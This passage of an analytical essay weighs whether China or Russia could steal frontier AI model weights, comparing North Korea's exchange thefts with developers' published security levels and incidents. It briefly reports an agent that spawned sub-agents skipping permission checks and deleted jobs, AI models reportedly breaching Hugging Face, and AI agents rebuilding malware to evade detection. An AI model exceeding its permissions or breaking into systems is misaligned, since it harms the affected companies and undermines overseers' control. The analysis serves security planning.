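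More importantly for the specialization objection, AI helps most where a hacker is weakest. In the earlier example, a larger rival with an 80% chance at four stages but only 5% at the fifth was less likely to succeed than North Korea, which had 50% at all five. Suppose that AI tools raise every chance below 60% to 60%. North Korea's overall chance becomes about 7.8% and the rival's about 25%, because the rival now matches North Korea at the fifth stage and is still stronger at the other four. Cheap AI recruiters would therefore make North Korea's specialization less important and premise 3 more secure.

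AI may not help equally at every stage. On an exposed server, Google found a system that could look for flaws and exploit them without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) treats this as a completed attack, but EconoTimes says that Google had described what the system's settings allowed and had not verified what it did. Google did not link the system to a state. Otto also reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. That may be acceptable to someone emptying a wallet in 20 minutes, but it is a serious drawback for someone who needs days or weeks to copy a model.

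## Whether risk tolerance and diplomatic costs break the comparison

Premise 4 is that China and Russia would try at least as hard as North Korea, and under no tighter constraints. One reason to doubt this is that North Korea has very little left to lose, which lets its hackers keep trying without worrying much about who finds out. The country was under heavy sanctions long before the Bybit and Binance thefts, so one more accusation does it little harm. It also has few computer networks that another country could attack in return.

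China sells goods to the countries whose companies it would steal from, and its leader holds regular summits with the American president. Russia wants Western governments to lift their sanctions. Either country might therefore attempt fewer thefts, or only those it expected to keep secret, which are usually harder. North Korea's success would then come partly from its freedom to take risks that stronger states avoid, and would be a poor guide to how often those states will succeed.

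### When a theft is worth attempting

A state that weighed costs against benefits would attempt a theft when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *C* + *k*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the prize, *q* is the chance that other governments blame the state, *C* is the punishment that blame would add to what the state already suffers, and *k* is the cost of the operation. Heavy sanctions can therefore make a government bolder, because they leave less punishment to add.

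Dividing by *p* gives the smallest prize worth trying for, (*q* × *C* + *k*) / *p*. The figures below are invented, except for *k*, which follows RAND's spending limits for one OC3 operation and one OC4 operation.

| | North Korea robs an exchange | China steals weights and expects a mild response | China steals weights and expects a severe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 5% | 5% | 5% |
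| Chance of blame, *q* | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of blame, *C* | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of the operation, *k* | $1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Smallest prize worth trying for | $40 million | $800 million | $60.2 billion |

In this example, North Korea gains from attacking any exchange with more than $40 million to steal, even though it is certain to be blamed. China gains only if it can steal at least 20 times as much when it expects a mild response, or about 1,500 times as much when it expects a severe one.

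The rule also implies that a cautious state gives up the targets whose value barely justifies the risk but still attacks the most valuable ones. China could run far fewer campaigns than North Korea in total and still run several against AI developers, if it valued their models highly enough.

The rule may overestimate how cautious a large state is in practice, because the people who choose targets may not be the ones who face the consequences of getting caught. A contractor like i-Soon, for example, earned money from an intrusion whether or not it later embarrassed the foreign ministry.

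### How caution changes the chance of success

Most simply, a cautious state would make fewer attempts. Binance caught 57 North Korean attempts in 2026, and each one gives investigators some evidence. If each had an independent 5% chance of being blamed on North Korea, the chance of blame for at least one would be about 95%. North Korea can tolerate that, but a state that wants to avoid publicity can't rely on persistence in the same way.

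Caution can also lower *p* by ruling out methods. For example, a cautious attacker might avoid approaching dozens of engineers with fake job offers because that leaves many witnesses. Suppose a reckless attacker succeeds in 10% of its campaigns, and an equally skilled but cautious attacker succeeds in 5% because it uses fewer methods. Five reckless campaigns have about a 41% chance of producing at least one success, and the cautious attacker needs eleven campaigns to match that. But a government that worries about blame is unlikely to run twice as many campaigns as one that doesn't. If it runs two campaigns, its chance of at least one success is about 10%.

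More patience, by contrast, makes each campaign slower but more likely to succeed. Over three years, a team that spends five months on each campaign can run seven, while a team that spends a year on each can run three. If the faster team succeeds 10% of the time and the slower one 20%, their chances of at least one success are about 52% and 49%. Patience therefore does little to support the objection unless a forecast has an early deadline. North Korea isn't especially impatient either, since it spent five months on its Binance campaign.

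Patience also matters more in stealing model weights than in stealing cryptocurrency, because copying the weights takes longer and has to go unnoticed. An intelligence service that fears blame already has to work slowly and covertly, so North Korea would lose much of its advantage from not caring who notices. It would still have the advantage of being able to try again after a failure.

### What blame has cost North Korea

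The United States has punished North Koreans for hacking since January 2015, when it sanctioned the RGB, two other organizations and ten people over the Sony attack. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer they linked to Sony, WannaCry and the Bangladesh theft, and in 2021 they charged two more men. None of the three has appeared in an American court. The Treasury sanctioned the Lazarus Group in 2019, and all of North Korea's largest thefts came after that.

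The Treasury was still adding sanctions against North Korea's helpers the day before the Binance theft. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) summarizes that round, which concerned North Korea's overseas technology workers. One of the ten was a Russian who, according to the Treasury, had carried out nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions for North Korean officials since January 2025. Sanctions on such helpers make laundering harder, but the Binance thieves took more than 3,000 times the amount he had allegedly converted.

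The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within two days. President Trump told reporters "I'm not concerned" and said that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to North Korea about it", according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Trump was still open to meeting Kim Jong Un. A week later, the State Department urged all UN members to enforce existing sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). South Korea was still considering sanctions of its own. The emphasis on existing sanctions suggests that few new ones would hurt North Korea.

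Taking back the money is a more effective response, though it reduces *V* rather than raising *C*. On November 12 the Justice Department announced that a court had authorized it to seize more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money (Reddy, *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft*, 2026). But the tracing company Elliptic estimated that the attackers still controlled about $3.25 billion that no issuer could freeze (Muncaster, *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea’s TraderTraitor*, 2026). That is nearly a tenth of North Korea's annual national income.

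North Korea does seem to mind the hacking accusation a little. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official, called it a "grave political provocation" meant to damage the country's image. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026), a South Korean official noted that this was her first statement on a hacking accusation and that North Korea's foreign ministry usually answers them. The official thought North Korea cared about its image because it wanted to look like a "normal state".

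Still, the diplomatic damage looks small. The next day, Kim Yo Jong said there was "no need" for dialogue with Washington, amid speculation about a summit later that month, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea denies Binance accusation, refuses dialogue with Washington* (2026). The refusal may have been a bargaining position. ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes North Korea's recent weapons tests as a likely attempt to gain leverage before any talks. But the United States was still offering a meeting after the largest theft on record, so the theft had not ruled one out.

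### What blame has cost Russia

The Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds hack in April 2021. It expelled ten Russian diplomats, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new Russian government bonds directly from the state. These measures also punished Russia for interfering in an American election, so they were only partly a response to SolarWinds. Two months later, Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva.

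The same hacking group broke into Microsoft in late 2023, so the punishment of 2021 evidently did not deter it. By then, Western governments had also frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the main international payments network, following the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Any further sanctions for hacking would have been trivial by comparison, so *C* had fallen for Russia for the same reason that it is low for North Korea.

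It may have risen again since. In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in China and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, though they remained divided over Ukraine (Scripps News, *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China*, 2026). A government that hopes to escape its sanctions has more to lose from a scandal than one that expects them to last. The objection therefore applies somewhat more to Russia now than it did in 2023, but still less than it does to China.

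### What blame has cost China

The best evidence that diplomacy can reduce Chinese hacking comes from 2015. The Obama administration was considering sanctions before a state visit by Xi, and during the visit the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. The following year, the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and China was also reorganizing its military hackers at about that time. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the agreement.

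Responses to later Chinese operations were mostly mild. In 2021 the United States and its allies blamed the Ministry of State Security for the attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers but imposed no sanctions over them. In January 2025 the Biden administration sanctioned one Chinese company over the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

The Trump administration planned to go further and sanction the Ministry of State Security, but it halted the plan to protect a trade truce, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). Under the truce, Washington had agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing had agreed to hold off on requiring licenses for exports of crucial rare earth minerals. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reported that the administration had made no public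 response to Salt Typhoon. That overlooks the technical warning that American agencies issued to victims in August 2025, though the warning did not punish China.

The truce restrains both China and the United States. Each has a great deal to lose from a break, so the United States is reluctant to punish China for spying. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration held off blacklisting the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the step. Metro TV's *Menurut Trump, AS dan Tiongkok Saling Memata-matai* (2026) reports that Trump said in November there was no point in asking China to stop spying, since both countries did it.

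China can also retaliate against the United States. *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China barred its organizations from doing business with seven American ones and tightened controls on drones bound for the United States. North Korea has no such leverage. China's economic power gives it more to lose, but also makes other governments less willing to punish it.

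The diplomatic consequences may be greater than public responses suggest, however. Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations were all still possible, and that earlier administrations had also softened their line on China during trade talks. The public might well not know if American hackers had retaliated.

American restraint also has limits. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the United States imposed new limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026. Reports of a contact between Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy had strengthened calls for tougher measures. China complained that the rules broke the truce but chose not to retaliate yet, and on November 24 it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals. Xi has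 a reason to want calm until a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

China could lose some of its cooperation with the United States on AI. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the American treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were due to meet again in Florida in December. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Will latest trade ‘speed bump’ slow China-US ties* (2026) thought in August that only a major action or a breach of the other side's core interests could stop a summit. It is unclear whether Washington would treat the theft of a frontier model as either.

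Differences in risk tolerance and diplomatic consequences might invalidate the comparison. Governments tend to tolerate spying on other governments more than the theft of a company's products, and the 2015 agreement covered only commercial theft. The mild response to Salt Typhoon, which collected intelligence, may therefore be a poor guide to the response if China stole a model that had cost an American company billions of dollars.

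### Whether a frontier model is worth the blame

In the invented example, a severe response meant that a theft was worth attempting only if the prize was at least about $60 billion. Whether a stolen model is worth that much depends on how the thief would use it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since a country like Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but the weights would be worth little if freely available models were only a couple of months behind.

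Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research. His hypothetical example is a model that makes research five times faster, which could let a country that was behind overtake its rivals. No one can reliably price such a model, but a government that expected AI to decide its military and economic position could easily value it above $60 billion. A model already on sale is probably worth less to China, especially since distillation can copy some of its ability more cheaply.

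Leaders decide based on the value they perceive rather than the true value. China's leaders may appreciate the stakes better now than Aschenbrenner thought they did in 2024. CBS News reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call the technology "super intelligence", though agreeing on a word is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

A state can also make a theft worthwhile by lowering *q*, the chance that it is blamed. Unlike stolen cryptocurrency, a stolen model leaves no public trail if the thief runs it only on its own machines. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond to a secret phrase, which would identify a stolen copy, but this works only if the thief lets outsiders use the copy. If China could cut its chance of blame from 30% to 3%, the smallest prize that would justify risking a severe response would fall from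 about $60 billion to about $6 billion.

But the consequences of being blamed would probably be worse if the stolen model were more valuable. The United States would have more reason to punish the theft of a system that could change the balance of power than the theft of a chatbot. It could also make the stolen model less valuable by cutting off China's access to rented overseas data centers, which would leave China with fewer chips to run it on. The Straits Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that these data centers would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Developers would also tighten their security, which might prevent further thefts.

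The objection seriously weakens the lower bound on likelihood. North Korea's attempts on exchanges can't show how often China will attack AI developers, because China has far more to lose and would have to hide much better. Still, China's attacks might not be rare, even if they are less frequent than North Korea's. China and Russia kept breaking into large technology companies after other governments had blamed them, so they evidently found many of those intrusions worth the consequences.

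The lower bound on capability mostly holds, because it concerns what a state could do if it tried. Long restraint could weaken a state's hackers a little by giving them less practice with the methods they avoided. But a government can change its orders in a day, and under the decision rule it has most reason to do so when a developer has just built something unusually valuable. Past restraint is therefore least reliable as a guide to how a state will treat the models that most need protection.

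## Whether AI developers are harder to rob than cryptocurrency exchanges

Premise 2 is that frontier AI developers are no better protected than rich exchanges against the methods North Korea used. If it is false, a determined state could fail to steal a model with those methods. Developers publish more about their security than exchanges do, and some state which attackers they don't expect to stop. These admissions are more credible than most companies' descriptions of their own defenses, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

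### Which attackers the developers say they can stop

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared several developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that each company promised to protect its weights against increasingly sophisticated attackers as its models became more dangerous. The companies differ in which attackers they cover.

The clearest statements come from Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's commitments are in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The entries for Meta and xAI come from 2025 documents and are weaker evidence of what those companies do now.

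| Developer | Attackers covered | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and insiders with little access | State programs that specifically target it, about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, and insiders with access to systems that process the weights |
| Google DeepMind | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for models that could help cause severe harm | Leading state hackers, until a model can automate AI research |
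| OpenAI | Depends on how capable the model is | No list of exclusions |
| Meta | Anyone trying to steal its riskiest models, as far as is practicable | No list of exclusions |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication |

Anthropic's second risk report again left out nation-state attackers who can build new attacks from zero-days, according to a security blog's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

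Anthropic's standard would exclude a North Korean campaign aimed specifically at the company. TraderTraitor is a state program, and the February report excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, giving new attack methods and compromised insiders only as examples. But another passage describes the excluded states as ones with capabilities like new zero-day attacks, which the Binance thieves apparently didn't need. On that narrower reading of the exclusion, the standard would cover a North Korean campaign that relied on fake recruiters.

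An operation could also become targeted partway through. If North Korean hackers tampered with a software package that thousands of companies use, they would not be targeting Anthropic specifically, and its standard should cover the attack. But if they then found that one infected computer belonged to an Anthropic engineer and went after the engineer's colleagues, much as they did at Binance after June, they would become a state program targeting the company.

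A North Korean who got a job at Anthropic under a false name might be excluded too. Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so even a mediocre programmer on a team with such access would qualify. Until May 2025, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's policy history (2026).

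Anthropic's security controls also obstruct the attackers it leaves out of scope, but Anthropic doesn't claim the controls would be enough to stop them.

Google DeepMind recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for models that could greatly help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 once AI has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4, the first level that RAND designed to stop leading state-sponsored groups, only once a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams. These are minimums, which Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed.

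Google DeepMind's reasons for not choosing a higher level of security are partly about who would use a stolen model. It argues that the people a model would help most with biological or chemical weapons have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But North Korea could steal a model for its own purposes and later sell or leak a copy, which those people could then use. On hacking, Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model, but it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much. This judgment about trade-offs doesn't show that the defenses would hold against a state.

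OpenAI's framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. A High model triggers security controls, but an outside reading, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to a Critical one. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI later paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

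### How secure outsiders think the developers are

Outside estimates of developers' security have risen a little. In 2024 Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in an AI security newsletter, now puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 and says that level would not stop attackers with the resources of a nation-state. Neither estimate is an audit, and no developer has published an audit that would settle the matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, judged only what Anthropic disclosed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he objected that the company had not added to its existing precautions, although it now had an unreleased model stronger than any it sold.

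If the SL3 estimate is right, it is a problem for premise 2. The Binance theft may have needed only an OC3 operation, which a developer that was really at SL3 should have been able to stop, at least before the attackers reached its weights. A developer between SL2 and SL3 might not have stopped them. North Korea could also put more people and money into a campaign against an AI developer than it needed at Binance, and SL3 is not meant to withstand such a campaign.

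Averages also hide differences between companies. A state that would settle for any frontier model can target the least secure developer, so an industry that averages SL3 is easier to rob than one in which every company is at SL3.

Some developers agree that they need more protection than they have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any company whose models could fully automate AI research or replace the few experts who can design new biological weapons. Anthropic's own commitments are weaker than this industry-wide recommendation. It had earlier promised to pause development if it could not meet the required level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of these promises make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might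 fall behind.

SL5 is further away. RAND wrote in 2024 that for sufficient security, companies would have to invest far more than they were on course to, and that they should start immediately. Anthropic has since launched what it calls "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests it doesn't think existing methods can stop them.

A central difficulty with SL5 is that it requires an isolated network, where customers can't reach the model. Anthropic already runs versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for American government users with security clearances. But isolating one copy gives little protection if a thief can take nearly the same model from an ordinary commercial server. A developer could more easily isolate a model that only its own researchers use, although moving their research to new servers might delay it by months.

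### Why a model is harder to take

An AI developer's most important advantage is that no customer needs to receive the weights. Money leaves an exchange all day, so Binance had to tell a theft apart from millions of ordinary withdrawals. A developer can treat almost any large outbound transfer of weights as an attack. The main exception is copying a model to a new data center.

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls, and several would have made the Binance theft harder:

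- Employees' computers run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance. This might have blocked the malware in the fake coding test. Attackers can sometimes get around such a rule by writing malware as a script for an approved program to run.
- A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. At Binance, one engineer's token was enough to deploy the container that reached the signing service. The rule is weaker if the attackers can deceive both people at once, as they did with Bybit's signers.
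- Privileged users must log in again every hour, and the systems reject commands from outside approved locations. Both measures make a stolen token less useful, but they do less against an intruder who controls an engineer's own computer and can wait for the next login.
- Network limits slow down any large transfer of data.

These are Anthropic's own descriptions, and it has withheld some details for security reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* redacts caveats on six of the ten controls, so readers can't tell whether those caveats are trivial.

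Limits on outgoing data are also harder to set on the servers that answer customers. Suppose a developer's models write a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes each, that is four terabytes of text, as much as a large model's weights, so a limit on the company's total traffic would be of little use. A limit on each machine works much better. If the developer spreads the work over 10,000 machines, each sends only about 400 megabytes a day, and a thief who kept to that rate on one machine would need 34 years to copy five terabytes. With 1,000 machines the thief would need less than two weeks. (These figures are invented, and real traffic includes images and other large files.)

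Without limits on data transfer, a file's size is not much of an obstacle to stealing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. In another intrusion, the same loose group went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

Before release, a developer can also keep a model on one or two clusters and give access to a limited number of staff, whereas thousands of servers may need to load it afterward. This limited exposure before release helps protect the models a state would value most, though researchers still testing a model may want easier access to it than a finished product would require.

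A developer that rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft also gets much of the protection of their security teams, which are far larger than any exchange's. But Microsoft's record against Chinese and Russian hackers shows that a large provider can fail. Storing model weights with several providers also gives attackers more chances to steal them. Customers can reach Anthropic's main models through all three companies. If each company held a copy of the weights and a campaign against each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of attackers stealing at least one copy would be about 14%.

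### Why a developer may be easier to enter

Frontier developers have been growing very fast, and every new data center adds systems to protect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* warns that the company is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality. Anthropic also expects attackers to improve faster than defenses as AI improves. It thinks weights will become more tempting as it closes other ways of getting at its models' abilities, such as distillation, because theft will then be the easiest route left. That would increase the number of attempts, *n*, even if each attempt's chance of success stayed the same.

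An exchange can forbid nearly all its staff to touch the signing service, but AI researchers need to experiment with models, change them and move them between systems. A developer that restricted access to its weights as tightly would slow down the work that keeps it ahead of its rivals. In 2024 Anthropic, evidently aware of this problem, planned to give researchers tools that didn't require direct access to weights and to replace lasting access with temporary permissions.

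AI agents make AI developers easier to rob because they can hold an employee's permissions and act much faster than the employee can check. In one case in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake and says that new controls would very likely prevent a repeat. No outsider was involved, but an intruder who took over such an agent would have had the same freedom.

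AI also makes malware harder to detect on a developer's computers. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware, then rebuild it until they no longer did. This is a bigger problem for companies that rely on spotting known threats than for those that allow only approved software, since a rule against unapproved programs blocks malware even if no one has identified it as malicious.

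Exchanges have also had more practice. Binance's staff learned something about the attackers from each of the 57 North Korean attempts that the exchange stopped. No AI developer has published a comparable count. Developers may have faced fewer attempts, or they may have faced many and not disclosed or noticed them. Less practice would make a developer slower to recognize a fake recruiter, but it probably wouldn't weaken a limit on outgoing data, which works whether or not anyone suspects an attack.

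### What intruders have reached so far

In several incidents, people have gotten into AI developers' systems or used their models without permission. None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of weights, which requires much more privileged access.

The best documented case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had held back from general release because it was so good at hacking. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that the contractors had not reached any model weights or customer data.

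They could ask the model questions but could not run their own copy, and Anthropic could end their access by disabling the key. Mowshowitz worried most that they might have used the model's answers for distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and these make another model substantially better at high-risk tasks. Two weeks could therefore be long enough for a well-prepared group.

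The incident still matters for weight theft because it shows that an intruder can go unnoticed at Anthropic for two weeks. At ten megabits per second, an intruder could copy about 1.5 terabytes in that time, which is only part of a multi-terabyte model. But the contractors worked through a supplier's platform, and Anthropic presumably watches the systems that hold its weights more closely than that platform.

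Very many people can have some access to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Claude through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, when the filters against biological weapons were not running. Outside vendors had vetted these people. North Korea might find it much easier to get a worker into one of these positions than into a job at Anthropic, but that worker would start several steps away from the weights.

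In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from staff discussions. Such discussions may reveal research methods, and an attacker would also learn from them who works on what. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a government.

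North Korean hackers have come close to stealing from an AI developer by tampering with software that other people maintain. In March 2026 they published altered versions of axios, a widely used free package for sending requests over the web. OpenAI reported that one of its automated processes had downloaded and run one of these versions. The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to check that OpenAI's apps are genuine. OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data or its intellectual property, but it replaced the certificate as a precaution. If the hackers had stolen the certificate, they could have passed off malware as an OpenAI app, which might have helped them break into many other companies.

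In June 2026 North Korean hackers also compromised Mastra, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. This target was closer to the AI industry, but such a toolkit is mainly useful to companies that build products on models, not the few that train them. Both compromises endangered anyone who installed the tampered code, so neither shows that North Korea was trying to steal a model.

North Koreans have also applied for AI jobs. Amazon, which trains its own models and hosts Anthropic's, said in December 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that they were seeking AI and machine learning positions. These applicants gained no access, and although their number indicates how hard North Korea is trying, it excludes anyone Amazon hired without noticing, who would matter most. Most such workers seem to want a salary, and AI jobs pay well,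 so their applications are weak evidence of interest in stealing model weights.

### How far stronger barriers lower the bound

These incidents fit premise 2 if it is limited to the first stages of an intrusion. AI developers hire remote staff, use outside code and depend on contractors, and nothing suggests that their engineers are harder to fool than Binance's. The premise is much weaker for the later stages, because stealing weights takes longer than stealing cryptocurrency and a developer has no routine withdrawals that could hide the theft. If a developer's controls work as described, the premise is probably false for those stages.

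Stronger barriers reduce the chance of success, but it can still be significant. Suppose a North Korean campaign against an exchange has a 5% chance of success, and that an AI developer's internal barriers would stop four out of five of the intruders who would have robbed the exchange. The chance per campaign falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one success in twenty campaigns falls from 64% to 18%. An attacker five times as likely as North Korea to succeed in each campaign against the AI developer would again have a 64% chance over twenty campaigns. China could plausibly have such an advantage in getting past the internal barriers, since its hackers have more practice at staying hidden and copying large amounts of data.

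## What is publicly known of state theft from AI developers

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state has stolen a frontier developer's weights. In the known thefts from AI developers, people took documents, staff discussions and the models' answers. This absence is awkward for the argument from North Korea. If China and Russia can do at least what North Korea has done, including about 100 known cryptocurrency thefts, one might expect at least one known theft of a model by now.

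### What people have taken from AI developers

The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets includes no model weights, but the files might have helped a company build machines for training its own models.

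While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

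In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. He received a prison sentence of a year less a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States sanctioned Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates over the theft (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

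So the courts have found a theft but no state behind it. The case is still informative about defenses, because the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding kept his job until December 2023, at least seven months after those uploads ended. A professional spy service could presumably take documents from an AI developer at least as well as Ding did. His theft therefore also gives a lower bound on state capability, though only for taking documents through an insider who already has access to them.

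Chinese AI companies have taken far more through distillation, by training their own models on the answers of American ones. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes what three developers disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and concentrated on coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and the grades could guide the training of its own model. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models and had hidden their access by going through other companies' services. Google reported similar attempts against Gemini.

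The accounts came from commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic to hide them. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

In April 2026 the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). In September three American security agencies said that six Chinese firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)). Anthropic named seven Chinese labs that month and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, more than nine times the total it had disclosed in February (ClawBeat's *Anthropic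 Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026)). Some labs also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026)).

Outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign gained. Distillation also isn't clearly state theft, because the developers accused companies. However, Just Security notes that the Chinese military has bought dozens of systems built on DeepSeek's models, so the state can benefit from distillation without ordering it.

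There is even less public evidence of states breaking into developers' networks. A 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging system exposed staff discussions, but executives did not think a government was behind it. OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* covered it. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models, not a state, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and moved through its internal systems (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

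### Four explanations for the lack of a known case

Four explanations could account for the missing case, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| China and Russia have not tried | Developers find few signs of state hackers near their weights, and attempts start when a model becomes valuable enough |
| They tried and failed | Developers have records of state hackers they blocked or expelled, and some of these cases become public |
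| They succeeded, but nobody noticed or disclosed it | Evidence comes out years later, through a leak, a defector or a late investigation |
| Cheaper methods made theft unnecessary | Chinese companies distill heavily, recruit experienced staff and stay close behind, and theft becomes more attractive if those methods stop working |

More than one can be true. Russia might not have tried while China tried and failed, for example.

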